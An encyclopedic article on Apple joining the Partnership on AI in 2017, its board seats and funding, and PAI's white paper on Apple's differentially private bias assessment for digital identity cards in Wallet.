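# Apple's founding membership of the Partnership on AI

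## How Apple came to join in January 2017

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit organisation in which companies, universities and civil society groups develop practices for responsible artificial intelligence. Five large technology companies announced it in September 2016. Apple joined on 27 January 2017, and PAI gave it the same founding-member status as the original five. Apple has remained a member since then. In October 2023, PAI appointed Apple's AI research director as chair of its board.

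### The launch without Apple

Amazon, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft, and Google with its London laboratory DeepMind announced the Partnership on Artificial Intelligence to Benefit People and Society (PAI) on 28 September 2016 at IBM's Watson headquarters in New York. PAI's first website, quoted at the time in BetaNews' *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft create Partnership on AI*, listed three aims: to formulate best practices for AI, to improve the public's understanding of it, and to provide an open platform for discussing its effects on people and society. *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons* (Lyons, 2018), which PAI's executive director gave to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018, lists a fourth aim, to encourage socially beneficial uses of AI.

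In their launch release, reproduced in TelecomTV's *Industry leaders establish partnership on AI best practices* (2016), the companies said members would do research together and publish it under an open licence. Each founding member would contribute money and research resources, and the board would have equal numbers of corporate and non-corporate members. The group did not intend to lobby governments, and it had no power to make anyone follow its advice. In a National Public Radio interview that appears in WYSO's *Tech Giants Team Up To Tackle The Ethics Of Artificial Intelligence* (2016), IBM vice president Guruduth Banavar said the group would discuss, publish and perhaps sponsor some research, and acknowledged that none of this would stop rogue uses of AI.

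Apple already had Siri, one of the best-known AI products of the time, and reporters noticed its absence from the partnership but disagreed about what it meant. National Public Radio reported that Apple was in talks to join. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why tech giants are forming an AI coalition* cited The Verge in reporting that Apple had not yet decided. BetaNews put "no sign of Apple" in its headline. AppleInsider's *AI initiative counts Google, Microsoft, IBM among its ranks, Apple declines invite* and Business Insider's *Apple refused to join Google and Facebook's new AI club* reported that Apple had declined to join.

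The evidence for a refusal is thin. Neither article names anyone who said that Apple had turned the offer down. Both quote Eric Horvitz, the Microsoft researcher who was co-chair of PAI, who said that the group had been in discussions with Apple, that Apple was enthusiastic, and that he hoped to see it join. Below its headline, AppleInsider reported only that Apple had not signed on "as of yet". Apple did not immediately answer Business Insider's request for comment. Four months later, Business Insider's *Apple has confirmed it is joining the Partnership on AI* repeated the claim, again without a source, that PAI had asked Apple to be a member from the outset and Apple had at first refused. Apple may have refused in private, but the public record supports only the milder account that the two sides were talking and Apple had not signed by launch day.

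### The announcement of 27 January 2017

Bloomberg broke the news on 26 January 2017, a day before the announcement. Citing people familiar with the situation, it reported that PAI could announce Apple's admission that week. Apple and PAI both declined to comment, according to the passage quoted in Constellation Research's *Apple Poised to Join Partnership on AI in Boost to Interoperability* (2017).

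PAI confirmed it the next day. In a statement printed in full in MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017), PAI said Apple had been "involved and collaborating with the Partnership" since before the launch and was "thrilled to formalize its membership". In the same statement, PAI named its first full board, which was to meet for the first time on 3 February. Apple's seat went to Tom Gruber, a co-creator of Siri. Apple had missed the launch, but it joined before the board had met or PAI had published a research programme.

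A fuller account of the early collaboration comes from one interview, in TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*. Jenny Murphy, a spokesperson, said Gruber and others at Apple had been "communicating and collaborating" with members of the board since before the launch. Murphy said Apple had given input on PAI's tenets and its memorandum of understanding (the document setting out what the parties meant to do together), but had not been able to formalise its membership in time for September. TechNewsWorld identifies Murphy only as a "company rep". Murphy most likely spoke for Apple, since the sentence is about people at Apple and PAI is not a company. But the article does not confirm this, and Murphy's phrase about Apple being "thrilled" to join closely follows the wording of PAI's own statement.

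Partnership on AI's *Tenets* lists eight short commitments that PAI's members "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Members promise to seek benefits from AI for as many people as possible, to listen to the public, to support open research on AI's ethical, social, economic and legal implications, and to be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders. They also promise to involve the business community, to make AI systems understandable to people, and to build a culture of cooperation among AI scientists. The longest tenet, on handling risks, commits members to protecting individuals' privacy and security, respecting the interests of everyone whom AI may affect, keeping researchers socially responsible, making the technology robust, and opposing uses that would violate human rights or international conventions. The tenets are statements of intent and set no threshold that a product must meet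 or penalty for a member that falls short.

BetaNews printed the eight tenets in its launch coverage, and Lyons attached the same eight to the 2018 testimony. The text did not change when Apple joined, so any input from Apple that shaped it must have come before 28 September 2016. That fits Murphy's claim of early collaboration. Horvitz's remark at the launch confirms that the two sides were in contact by then, but not that Apple helped with the drafting. In DeepMind's launch-day post, *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) credited Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft with forming the organisation alongside DeepMind, and did not mention Apple. The claim that Apple helped draft the tenets therefore rests on what Apple and PAI said in January 2017, when both had reason to present Apple as a founder.

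Gruber gave Apple's reasons for joining in a short statement, which Vanian (2017) reported for Fortune in *Apple Is Now a Member of a Big Artificial Intelligence Group*. Gruber welcomed the industry's engagement with the opportunities and concerns that machine learning had created. Gruber said that playing an active part would be good for Apple, its customers and the industry, and that Apple wanted to help drive discussion of "how to advance AI while protecting the privacy and security of consumers". Privacy and security were the only concerns Gruber named, although PAI's list of subjects also included jobs, bias and safety. The tenets had contained a line on both privacy and security since September, so Apple could sign them without asking for anything new. It is unknown whether Apple had proposed that line.

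### Why it took four months

Neither PAI nor Gruber explained the delay. Murphy's remark that Apple "wasn't able to formalize its membership in time" is the closest to an official explanation, but it does not include a reason. All other explanations are inferences by journalists and analysts.

Many commentators pointed to Apple's habits to explain why it had not joined sooner. In September 2016 Business Insider observed that Apple was more secretive than its rivals and tended to prefer working alone on new technology. AppleInsider cited the Bluetooth Special Interest Group, the industry body behind the wireless standard, as a precedent. Other companies formed the group in 1998, and Apple joined its leading tier only in 2015, more than a decade after first putting Bluetooth in a product. On this reading, the four-month delay needs no special explanation and was short by Apple's standards.

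A second explanation starts from Apple's policy on publishing AI research, which did change between the launch and January. Apple had long kept its AI researchers from publishing their work. In November 2016 Yann LeCun, then head of AI research at Facebook and a member of PAI's board, argued that such a ban drives scientists away, because their careers depend on work that other people can read. Business Insider quoted the remark when Apple joined, but Apple had dropped the policy by then. In October it had hired Ruslan Salakhutdinov of Carnegie Mellon University to direct its AI research. *Apple to start publishing its AI research* (domain-b, 2016) reports that on 5 December, at the Neural Information Processing Systems conference in Barcelona, Salakhutdinov showed a slide that read "Can we publish? Yes". Apple's first AI paper, on training systems with simulated images, came out later that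 month. *Apple Has Finally Published Its First AI Research Paper* (Reisinger, 2016) notes that the paper was submitted on 15 November, so the change was under way weeks before the slide.

Nobody at Apple is on record as linking the new publishing policy to PAI, though the order of events suggests a connection. PAI's founders had promised to publish research under an open licence, and a company that forbade its scientists to publish would have been an awkward signatory. But the tenet on open research concerns the social and ethical implications of AI, so a company could support that work while keeping its product research to itself. Apple may simply have changed its policy and joined PAI for the same reason, to attract researchers. Engadget's *Apple will publish its AI research* (2016) described the new policy as at least partly a way to attract those who want public credit for their work.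 MacRumors mentioned the same motive in its report on the membership, next to a list of the AI companies that Apple had recently bought.

Charles King, an analyst at Pund-IT, told TechNewsWorld that Apple does things "on its own timeline" and supposed that it might have wanted to see how the members were organising themselves, whether they were serious and whether the effort would last. There was little to see by January 2017, because PAI had no full board until the day Apple joined, and it had no research programme. If Apple was already commenting on the founding documents, as Murphy said, it also had a closer view than an outsider. King's guess is still compatible with Murphy's account, since a company can help draft a document and delay signing it.

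Paul Teich of Tirias Research commented more on why Apple joined than on when. He saw Apple joining the rest of the industry in "presenting a common front" about the promise of AI to people outside the field. Fortune's reporters took a similar view of the partnership as a whole. At the launch, Parloff (2016) wrote in *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft* that the group appeared to be aimed, at least in part, at defusing public concern about AI. Vanian made the point again in January, writing that the companies were competitors but all stood to gain from countering negative attitudes, including the criticism that their software depended on gathering huge amounts of personal data. Gruber's emphasis on privacy fits that reading, but it fits equally well with the possibility that Apple cared about privacy and wanted the industry to discuss it. His statement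 is only a few sentences long, which is too little to distinguish between the two.

### What "founding member" means

Apple could become a founding member of PAI months after the body was formed because PAI uses the phrase for a class of membership. SiliconANGLE's *Apple joins ethical AI research group as founding member* (2017) reported that a founding backer contributes money and research resources, and in exchange may appoint one of its employees to the board. Apple accepted those terms and got a board seat.

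Early involvement was evidently not enough to make an organisation a founding member. When the research institute Data & Society joined PAI in May 2017, its announcement named Apple as a founding member, along with Amazon, Facebook, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft (Data & Society, 2017). It listed the American Civil Liberties Union, OpenAI and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, as "existing Partners", although the founders had already been in talks with AAAI when they announced PAI in September 2016.

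PAI's own accounts differ on whether Apple was a founder. Lyons's biography in PAI's 2018 testimony to Congress includes Apple among the companies that founded PAI. *PAI Announces New Institutional Board Directors*, from November of that year, counts Apple among the "founding for-profit Partners". PAI's governance page, *Transparency and Governance*, names Apple first among the six companies whose multi-year grants originally supported the organisation. But *Progress Through Partnership*, the page marking PAI's tenth anniversary in 2026, gives the founders as "five major tech companies" and lists Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft. Its timeline has no entry for Apple's arrival in 2017.

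The governance page and the anniversary page can both be right because they describe different things. The anniversary page's 2016 entry describes the launch by five companies, and beside it PAI reproduces a New York Times headline about "5 Tech Giants". The governance page covers the companies that initially funded the organisation and held its first corporate board seats. By the time the first board met, six companies fit this description, including Apple.

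An older PAI page, *Frequently Asked Questions*, from about 2021, is harder to defend. It states that PAI was formally established in late 2016, led by researchers representing six companies, including Apple. But Apple did not formalise its membership until January 2017, according to PAI's statement that month. That account is accurate only if Apple's informal work before the launch counts as helping to lead the founding, and the public evidence for that work comes only from PAI and one spokesperson.

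## The board seat and the money

Apple had the same formal position as the five launch companies from PAI's first board meeting onwards, regardless of how PAI describes its founding. It appointed one director and helped fund the organisation.

### What the board decides

The Partnership on AI's bylaws require its board to have equal numbers of directors from nonprofits and companies, according to its governance page. In 2017 the board had twelve directors, six from each group. Apple, Amazon, Facebook, IBM and Microsoft each had a seat. Google and DeepMind, which belong to the same parent company, took turns filling the sixth company seat.

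Six independent members sat opposite the companies. Ravipati, in *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board*, listed them:

- Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI
- Jason Furman, formerly President Obama's top economic adviser
- Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence
- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
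- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation

OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but Ravipati noted that its supporters included Microsoft and Amazon Web Services. One of the six independent members therefore worked for an organisation that two of the founding companies backed. As PAI describes them, the bylaws balance the board by the legal form of each director's employer, not by who funds it.

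The board oversees PAI's affairs, approves its overall research and strategic framework, and votes on every application to become a Partner. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* for 2024 records that the board also approves the chief executive's salary. But directors do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this keeps them from dictating its findings, even when those findings conflict with the founding companies' profit interests. An Apple director can therefore help decide which broad subjects PAI works on, but has no formal say in what a particular study concludes.

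In its November 2018 announcement of Apple's second director, Partnership on AI said the founding companies' directors held term-limited appointments "on behalf of their institutions". Five years later it called the board a body of "expert volunteer advisors". The first description fits the founders' seats better, since Apple's seat passed from one Apple employee to another.

### Tom Gruber, 2017–2018

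Tom Gruber worked on AI long before Siri. According to the Computer History Museum's *Tom Gruber*, he did research at Stanford University on ontology engineering, the design of formal vocabularies that let computers share knowledge. He later founded Siri Inc. with Dag Kittlaus and Adam Cheyer, and was its chief technology officer and head of design. Siri Inc. released Siri as an iPhone app in 2010, and Apple bought the company two months later. Kittlaus left Apple in 2011 and Cheyer in 2012. By the time Apple joined PAI, Gruber was the only one of the three still there, as head of Siri's advanced development group.

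Gruber left almost no public record as a director. PAI said in January 2017 that Gruber would help to provide direction and oversee its general activities, which are duties any board member has. Apart from the joining statement about privacy and security, Gruber made no known public remarks on PAI's work. Cult of Mac's *Siri's last remaining co-founder retires from Apple* mentions a 2017 TED talk in which Gruber argued for "humanistic AI" that augments human skills such as memory. The talk shows what Gruber thought AI was for, but not what Gruber did on the board. PAI keeps board minutes, but its 2024 tax return does not list them among the documents the public can request.

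Gruber had left Apple by 18 July 2018, when MacRumors' *Last Siri Co-Founder, Tom Gruber, Retires From Apple* relayed a report by the technology news site The Information. An Apple spokesperson had confirmed the retirement to The Information and said Gruber was leaving to pursue "personal interests in photography and ocean conservation". PAI announced a replacement in November. It is unclear whether Gruber kept the seat until then.

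Jerremy Holland probably replaced Gruber on the board in 2018. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, an entry in a database of nonprofit tax filings, lists Holland, and not Gruber, among PAI's directors for 2017. But that list also includes Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, whom PAI announced alongside Holland in November 2018 as Facebook's replacement for Yann LeCun, so PAI probably completed its 2017 return late in 2018 and entered the directors it had by then. Holland has also given 2018 as the year of joining the board.

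### Jerremy Holland, from 2018

Holland was Apple's Director of AI Research when PAI announced the appointment, and still held that title in PAI's announcements of 2023 and 2026. As director in 2018, Holland led a group that studied machine learning for autonomous systems, health and other uses. Holland had earlier run the Apple team that worked on face recognition and automatic image enhancement for cameras and photos. Like Gruber, Holland brought up privacy on joining, saying that AI should augment human abilities "while protecting the privacy of users' personal information".

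On 4 October 2023, the Partnership on AI announced Holland as chair, succeeding the founding chair, Microsoft's Eric Horvitz. Horvitz remained a full director with the title Chair Emeritus. Jatin Aythora of the BBC and Joelle Pineau of Meta became vice-chairs, so employees of two founding companies held two of the board's three leading posts.

The chair's post is part-time and unpaid. PAI's 2024 tax return lists Holland as working an average of one hour a week. That figure may be nominal, since PAI entered it for nearly all its directors, but it suggests that the chair oversees PAI rather than managing it day to day. Holland's public remarks as chair are mostly ceremonial, such as welcoming three new directors and thanking three departing ones in August 2025.

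Aythora, who directs research and development at the BBC, replaced Holland as chair of Partnership on AI. The announcement is undated, but Partnership on AI's blog index dates it to 25 March 2026. According to the announcement, the change happened because Holland's service term ended. Holland had been chair for just under two and a half years. Aythora is the first chair from outside the founding companies.

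### Apple's seat today

Apple still appears to have its seat. In late November 2026, Partnership on AI's *Our Team* listed Holland among the directors as Chair Emeritus, affiliated with Apple. PAI did not specify in its March announcement whether Holland would keep a vote. Horvitz kept one under the same title in 2023, so Holland probably has one too. If so, the term limit on founders' directors is loose, since Holland has now been on the board for about eight years.

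Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft also have directors on the November roster. IBM's Roslyn Docktor joined the board in August 2025, according to Partnership on AI's announcement and the date in its blog index, but the roster no longer lists Docktor or anyone else from IBM. A founding company can evidently be without a director, at least for a time.

The roster lists 17 directors. Eight appear to come from companies, if Lama Nachman still counts, who joined in 2023 while working at Intel but is now listed without an employer. The other nine come from universities, foundations, civil society groups and the BBC. A new director from IBM would restore an even split.

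Apple had one of the board's 12 seats in 2017 and has one of 17 now, alongside newer corporate members such as OpenAI and Capital One. Partnership on AI's report on its work in 2025 still lists Apple as a Partner, along with IBM.

### PAI's finances

Besides the founding companies' multi-year grants, PAI receives an annual charitable contribution from every corporate Partner. It treats its primary corporate funding as general operating support, which means the money goes to the organisation as a whole and not to a particular project. These payments are legally gifts, and the donor gets no goods or services in return. PAI says it uses this arrangement to prevent corporate funders from gaining undue influence over its agenda or programmes.

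The tax filings that ProPublica has collected show how PAI's finances developed:

| Year | Revenue ($ million) | Expenses ($ million) | Net assets at year end ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | 6.59 |
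| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | 7.24 |

In its first two years PAI took in $17.7 million and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit for five years in a row, using $7.3 million of its savings. Since the founding companies supported PAI at the start, their early grants probably paid for a good part of its work well into the 2020s. PAI had a surplus again in 2024. Most of its revenue that year came from contributions, which totaled $8.38 million, and another $523,000 came from rent.

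In 2025, 53% of PAI's revenue came from companies and 47% from philanthropy. The returns do not give this split for earlier years, but they include a measure of how much PAI depends on large donors. PAI qualifies as a public charity by showing that at least a third of its support comes from a broad base. Most donors' gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of the charity's total support over five years. PAI's total support from 2020 to 2024 was $35.0 million, so the limit was about $701,000 per donor, or an average of $140,000 a year.

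Donations above the limit of $701,000 per donor added up to $15.0 million, out of $33.3 million in contributions. PAI still passed the test comfortably, with 52.39% of its support counting as public. Large donors supplied more than 45% of contributions, because the $15.0 million leaves out the first $701,000 from each of them. The return does not name these donors, who may be companies or foundations.

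### What Apple pays

PAI's documents about its funding don't state how much Apple gives. The tax returns list only totals. The *Funding Disclosure* accompanying PAI's study of Apple's digital identity cards confirms that Apple makes charitable contributions as a founding Partner but gives no amount. It is therefore impossible to tell whether Apple is one of the large donors in the public-charity test, or what share of the corporate 53% it contributes.

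Some of PAI's philanthropic funders are more open. The Ford Foundation's grant record, *Partnership on AI to Benefit People and Society*, shows $550,000 for August 2023 to July 2025, an initial $400,000 plus a later increase of $150,000. Like Apple, Ford both funds PAI and has an employee on its board, Lori McGlinchey, but outsiders can look up what Ford paid. In 2026 PAI announced a $500,000 grant from Humanity AI, a pooled philanthropic fund. PAI could presumably publish its corporate contributions in the same way, if the companies agreed.

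### How far the rules limit a funder

The rule on general operating support blocks the most direct kind of influence, since Apple cannot require PAI to spend its regular contribution on a study Apple wants. But the rule covers only "primary" corporate funding, so companies could still give extra money for a specific purpose.

Microsoft made such a gift in December 2024, when it paid to establish the SAIGE Fund. Partnership on AI (PAI) created the fund to support a new body of experts that was to advise on AI safety and responsibility and "inform PAI's agenda-setting". Natasha Crampton, who sits on PAI's board for Microsoft, spoke for the company in the announcement, and Holland welcomed the fund as chair. PAI did not state the amount. A founding company with a board seat had thus paid for a body that would help shape PAI's agenda, which the rule on unearmarked money is partly meant to protect.

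The SAIGE Council, which came out of the gift, does not appear to be under Microsoft's control. When the Partnership on AI launched it in October 2025, most of its 13 members were academics. One worked at Microsoft and another, Quiñonero Candela, at OpenAI. PAI's chief executive chairs the council and presented it as a way to strengthen PAI's independence. Still, the gift shows that PAI accepts company money for a specific purpose. There is no record of a similar gift from Apple.

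Although the rule keeps directors away from findings, the board approves the research framework, so it can influence PAI's work before any study begins. If it never approves a subject, PAI will not publish an unwelcome finding about it. Having equal numbers of company and nonprofit directors offers some protection, because the companies cannot push a strategy through without nonprofit support. But if the board decides by simple majority, either half could block a proposal by voting together. Apple has only one vote, so it would need allies to block one. Without access to the minutes, nobody outside the board can tell whether the companies have ever voted as a group.

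PAI also has a conflict-of-interest policy for directors. According to its 2024 return, a person with a financial interest must disclose that interest to the board or committee considering the transaction or arrangement. That would cover a contract between PAI and a director's firm. It is less clear whether the policy would apply when the board discusses research that could embarrass a director's employer, which is the kind of conflict that worries PAI's civil society critics.

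The rules also cannot stop a company that dislikes PAI's direction from leaving and ending its contributions, and PAI's staff know this without being told. The contribution is almost certainly a trivial expense for Apple, but PAI gets about half its revenue from companies. At the end of 2024 PAI had net assets worth about ten months of spending, so it could probably absorb the loss of one corporate funder, but it would struggle if several left at once.

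## The study of Apple's digital identity cards

Apple cannot earmark its regular contribution for a particular study, but it has supplied PAI with the material for one. *Eyes Off My Data*, a white paper that Villeneuve, Park and McCullough wrote as PAI staff, examines how Apple checks whether its digital identity cards work equally well for different groups of people. PAI announced the paper on 13 December 2023, ten weeks after naming Holland as chair of its board.

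### Why Apple needs demographic data

IDs in Wallet, which Apple released in 2022, lets people store a US state driver's licence or identity card on an iPhone and show it instead of the physical card. In November 2025 the feature was available in 12 states and Puerto Rico, according to Apple (2025). Biometric Update's *US states deepen mobile ID rollouts as focus shifts to verification* (2026) reports that Illinois launched it that month.

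To add a card, a user photographs both sides of it and takes a selfie, and may have to smile or turn their head. The phone checks the quality of the images, and the phone and Apple both check that the selfie shows a live person. The state then compares the selfie with the photo it has on file. Apple's *IDs in Wallet & Privacy*, a notice dated 12 December 2025, explains that states may use facial recognition for this and that the state, not Apple, decides whether to approve the card. Apple also sends the state a fraud indicator based partly on how the person uses the device.

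Any of these steps could go wrong more often for some groups than for others. Villeneuve and colleagues mention computer vision's known problems with gender and race. Companies can test for such problems before release, but they cannot foresee everything that will happen with real users, so Apple also runs a fairness assessment on the live system. To compare approval rates between groups, Apple has to know which group each applicant belongs to.

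People have good reasons to withhold demographic data. It can help someone identify them in a supposedly anonymous dataset, and it may reach a government agency or an advertiser. Villeneuve and colleagues give the example of a person living where gay sex is a crime, who would be safer not telling a company their sexual orientation. But a company that collects no demographic data cannot tell whether its product discriminates. Some companies may prefer not to know, because they could face legal consequences if they find bias and have no plan to fix it.

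### How Apple collects the data

Apple uses a technique called differentially private federated statistics. In federated statistics, each phone does calculations on its own data and sends back only results, so the raw data stays on the phone. Differential privacy adds random noise to hide what any one person contributed. The white paper and Apple's support page describe the process, which has five steps:

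1. At the end of setup, Apple asks the user to share some demographic data. Sharing is optional.
2. Apple's analysts send phones a question that the company has approved in advance, called a query. Each phone works out its answer from the data it holds.
3. The phone adds noise to the answer before sending it.
4. A server combines the answers from many phones into one report. Apple uses the combined data to see whether the states' decisions differ between groups.
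5. After 90 days, Apple can no longer get the data from the device. A user can end the sharing sooner by turning off "Improve ID Verification" in the phone's settings.

The white paper gives age range and sex as examples of what Apple asks for. Apple's 2025 notice lists age, sex, apparent skin tone and, if available, race or ethnicity.

Because the question comes at the end of setup, the assessment probably misses people who give up earlier, for instance because the phone keeps rejecting their selfie. Apple may keep anonymous totals showing where users have trouble, but it does not mention in its notice breaking these down by demographic group.

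The notice also describes the bias check only for driver's licences and state IDs, and mentions no similar check for Digital ID. Apple launched Digital ID in November 2025, and people create it from a US passport. Apple itself verifies the passport and decides whether to issue the ID, so any bias in those decisions would be Apple's.

### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy has an exact definition. A procedure M satisfies it if, for every pair of datasets D and D′ that differ in one person's data, and for every set of results S:

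Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) in S]

The symbols mean the following:

- D is a dataset, and D′ is the same dataset with one person's data added or removed. Some versions of the definition change the person's data instead.
- M is a procedure that takes a dataset and produces a result using random noise.
- S is any set of results that M might produce, such as "an estimated refusal rate above 20%".
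- Pr is the probability of getting a result in S, given the randomness in M.
- e is the mathematical constant 2.718..., and ε (epsilon) is a number, zero or greater, that sets how strong the protection is.

The inequality means that one person's data can make any result at most e^ε times as likely. It also holds with D and D′ swapped, so the data cannot make a result less likely by more than the same factor. At ε = 0, every result would be equally likely whatever anyone's data contained, so privacy would be perfect but the results would be useless. The factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1 and about 22,000 at ε = 10.

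Villeneuve and colleagues describe an ε of 0 or 1 as highly private, 2 to 10 as giving some privacy, and anything above 10 as giving little or none. A company could therefore truthfully advertise differential privacy while giving users almost no privacy. Neither the white paper nor Apple's privacy pages give the ε that Apple uses for IDs in Wallet, so outsiders cannot judge how strong its protection is.

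Researchers also call ε the privacy budget, because each answer uses up some privacy. In the simplest accounting the values add up, so three answers at ε = 1 use as much of the budget as one at ε = 3, and the factor rises from 2.7 to about 20. Villeneuve and colleagues therefore suggest that a company could set one limit for all the queries it sends in a month, instead of a separate limit for each query.

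### A worked example

The numbers in this example are illustrative, not Apple's settings. Suppose each phone reports whether the state refused its owner a card, and the report is correct with probability 0.75 and wrong with probability 0.25. A refused applicant's phone is then three times as likely to report a refusal as an approved applicant's phone. This gives e^ε = 3, so ε = ln 3, or about 1.1.

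A single report reveals little. If the state refuses 10% of applicants in a group, 30% of their phones will report a refusal, and most of those reports will be false. Someone who sees one of them can conclude only that there is a 25% chance that the phone's owner was refused.

An analyst can correct for the noise across the whole group. If the true refusal rate is f, the expected share of phones reporting a refusal is 0.25 + 0.5f. The analyst subtracts 0.25 from the observed share and doubles the result. When 30% of phones report a refusal, this gives the correct rate of 10%.

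But doubling the remainder also doubles its random error. If q is the expected share of phones reporting a refusal and n is the number of phones, the standard error of the estimate, which is roughly its typical distance from the truth, is 2√(q(1 − q)/n). The result depends heavily on the size of the group:

| Group | Phones | True refusal rate | Expected share reporting a refusal | Standard error |
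|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Large | 10,000 | 10% | 30% | 0.9 points |
| Small | 100 | 30% | 40% | 9.8 points |

The state approves 90% of the large group and 70% of the small one, so the small group's approval rate is 78% of the large group's. This breaches the "80% rule", a simple test for discrimination that a California employment commission designed. Under the rule, the worst-off group's success rate should be at least 80% of the best-off group's.

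An analyst could easily miss the breach. The small group's true approval rate is 70%, just two points below the 72% needed to pass the test. The standard error is almost 10 points, so the group would wrongly appear to pass about four times in ten. A 95% confidence interval for its refusal rate would typically run from about 11% to about 49%, a range that includes both near equality and a severe problem.

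Privacy noise causes only part of this uncertainty. Without the noise, the standard error for 100 people would still be 4.6 points. Raising ε to 2 would lower the standard error from 9.8 to about 6.3 points. At ε = ln 3, reducing it to one point would take about 9,600 phones from the small group.

The example assumes that the analyst already knows which group each phone belongs to. The real problem is harder because Apple has to protect that information too. *Samplable Anonymous Aggregation for Private Federated Data Analysis* (Talwar, Jina and colleagues, 2023), a paper by Apple researchers, describes one existing method that could do this. Each phone holds a row of yes-or-no entries, one for every possible answer, and flips each entry with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.25 when ε = ln 3. If "small group, refused" were one of the possible answers, all 10,100 phones would add noise to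 that count, and the standard error would be about 87 people when the true count is 30.

If a server collected the true answers and added noise once to the total, the standard error from the noise could be as low as about 1.3 people for the same ε, but everyone would have to trust the server with their raw data. Talwar and colleagues set out to get most of this accuracy without that trust. In their design, each phone in a random subset splits its data between two or more servers, which compute only the total. The data stays hidden as long as at least one server is honest. Apple does not indicate on its privacy pages whether IDs in Wallet uses this system.

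### How PAI carried out the study

PAI held two three-hour online workshops with 38 experts from industry, universities and civil society. The experts specialised in data privacy, algorithmic fairness, and racial, disability, gender and LGBTQIA+ equity. The people PAI thanked by name included Albert Fox Cahn of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a privacy group, and Rachel Cummings, a professor at Columbia University. They also included employees of Google, Amazon and Sony AI, but nobody identified as working for Apple.

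In small groups, the experts discussed how to collect demographic data inclusively and whether Apple's technique could be private and accurate for every demographic group. PAI's researchers also reviewed the literature and talked to Apple staff every week. They spoke regularly with the product and engineering teams and sometimes with business development, marketing and legal staff.

Partnership on AI paid for the whole study, including the workshops. In its funding disclosure, PAI notes that an Apple employee sat on its board when the paper came out, but not that this employee was the chair. The white paper opens with a statement that it is the independent work of PAI's staff and does not reflect Apple's opinions. PAI's *2023 Annual Report* (2024), by contrast, says that PAI researched and published the paper "in collaboration with PAI founding partner Apple".

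The study's evidence is expert opinion. PAI did not test Apple's system, analyse data from its users or simulate how well the method would detect bias. The white paper also does not record how many of the experts supported each recommendation.

### What the experts advised

The experts concluded that protecting privacy is not enough to deal with algorithmic bias, or even with all the risks of collecting demographic data. Adding noise can hide who gave an answer, but if a form's only options are "male" and "female", no value of ε will show how the system treats nonbinary people. A privacy technique does not stop a company from asking marginalised communities for more and more data in the name of fairness. The white paper also recommends giving assessment teams enough time, money and management support to fix any gaps they find.

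Several of Apple's choices matched the experts' advice. Apple asks people to opt in, tells them in simple terms what data they will share, limits use of the data to 90 days, and controls which queries its analysts can send. Adding noise on the phone also fits the paper's recommendation to use local differential privacy, in which no raw data reaches the company.

Apple's choice of demographic categories fits the advice less well. In their white paper, Villeneuve and colleagues recommend original research into which categories matter for a product and how communities define themselves, because government categories have known limitations. Apple takes age, sex and, if available, race or ethnicity from a government document. It also infers skin tone from an image. Villeneuve and colleagues warn that this practice can misclassify people and deny them a say in how they are described. They recommend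 letting people identify themselves or check what the company has inferred. Apple tells users in its notice that they can review the information in their settings, but does not mention correcting it.

The experts wanted people who are asked for consent to know how the company will protect and use their data, and how long it will keep it. Even a well-designed consent process can distort the results, because the people with the most to fear may be the least likely to share their data. Villeneuve and colleagues cite research on the US census that found that a citizenship question led people to skip more questions and made them less likely to report Hispanic members of their household. They recommend outreach to communities that the data might otherwise miss, but their account of Apple's assessment does not describe any.

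The white paper advises companies to set the privacy budget, ε, around the needs of the people most at risk of algorithmic harm rather than those of the majority, but it does not recommend a particular value. Setting it is difficult because these people often need both strong privacy and accurate measurement. A low ε can hide a small group in the results, while a high one exposes people who may already face surveillance. The paper suggests that some groups might accept a higher ε if it helped to uncover and fix bias against them.

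Adding noise on each phone, as the paper recommends, makes this conflict worse, as the worked example shows. The paper also recommends considering secure aggregation, a cryptographic method that reveals only the combined total. It presents this as extra protection, but it could also help small groups, because each phone can add less noise if nobody sees its individual report.

The 90-day limit involves a similar trade-off. A short period protects people from repeated queries, but it also leaves fewer members of a small group in the data at any one time. The paper gives the example of a religious sect with 20 members among 500 people, all of whom might have to consent within the same period for the company to analyse the group accurately. Several experts praised the limit, but it may leave Apple with too little data on small groups, especially in states with few users.

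Villeneuve and colleagues also urge companies to explain publicly what they mean by fairness. They say the 80% rule could be a starting point for finding problems, but warn that a company using it should not claim to ensure fairness for all users. Apple says it checks whether outcomes differ between groups, but does not specify on its privacy pages how large a difference would count as a problem or which test it uses.

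### Results and later use

The white paper states that it was not the role of PAI or the experts to assess the technique's success at Apple. Their approval of the opt-in and the 90-day limit therefore concerns the design of the assessment and is not evidence that IDs in Wallet treats people equally.

Apple does not appear to have published any fairness results. The white paper does not include approval rates by group or the number of users who agreed to share their data. Apple's support page and privacy notice explain the purpose of the assessment, but not its results. It is therefore unknown whether Apple found any gaps or had enough data to detect them. Apple could presumably publish approval rates for large groups without identifying anyone, since its method produces combined figures.

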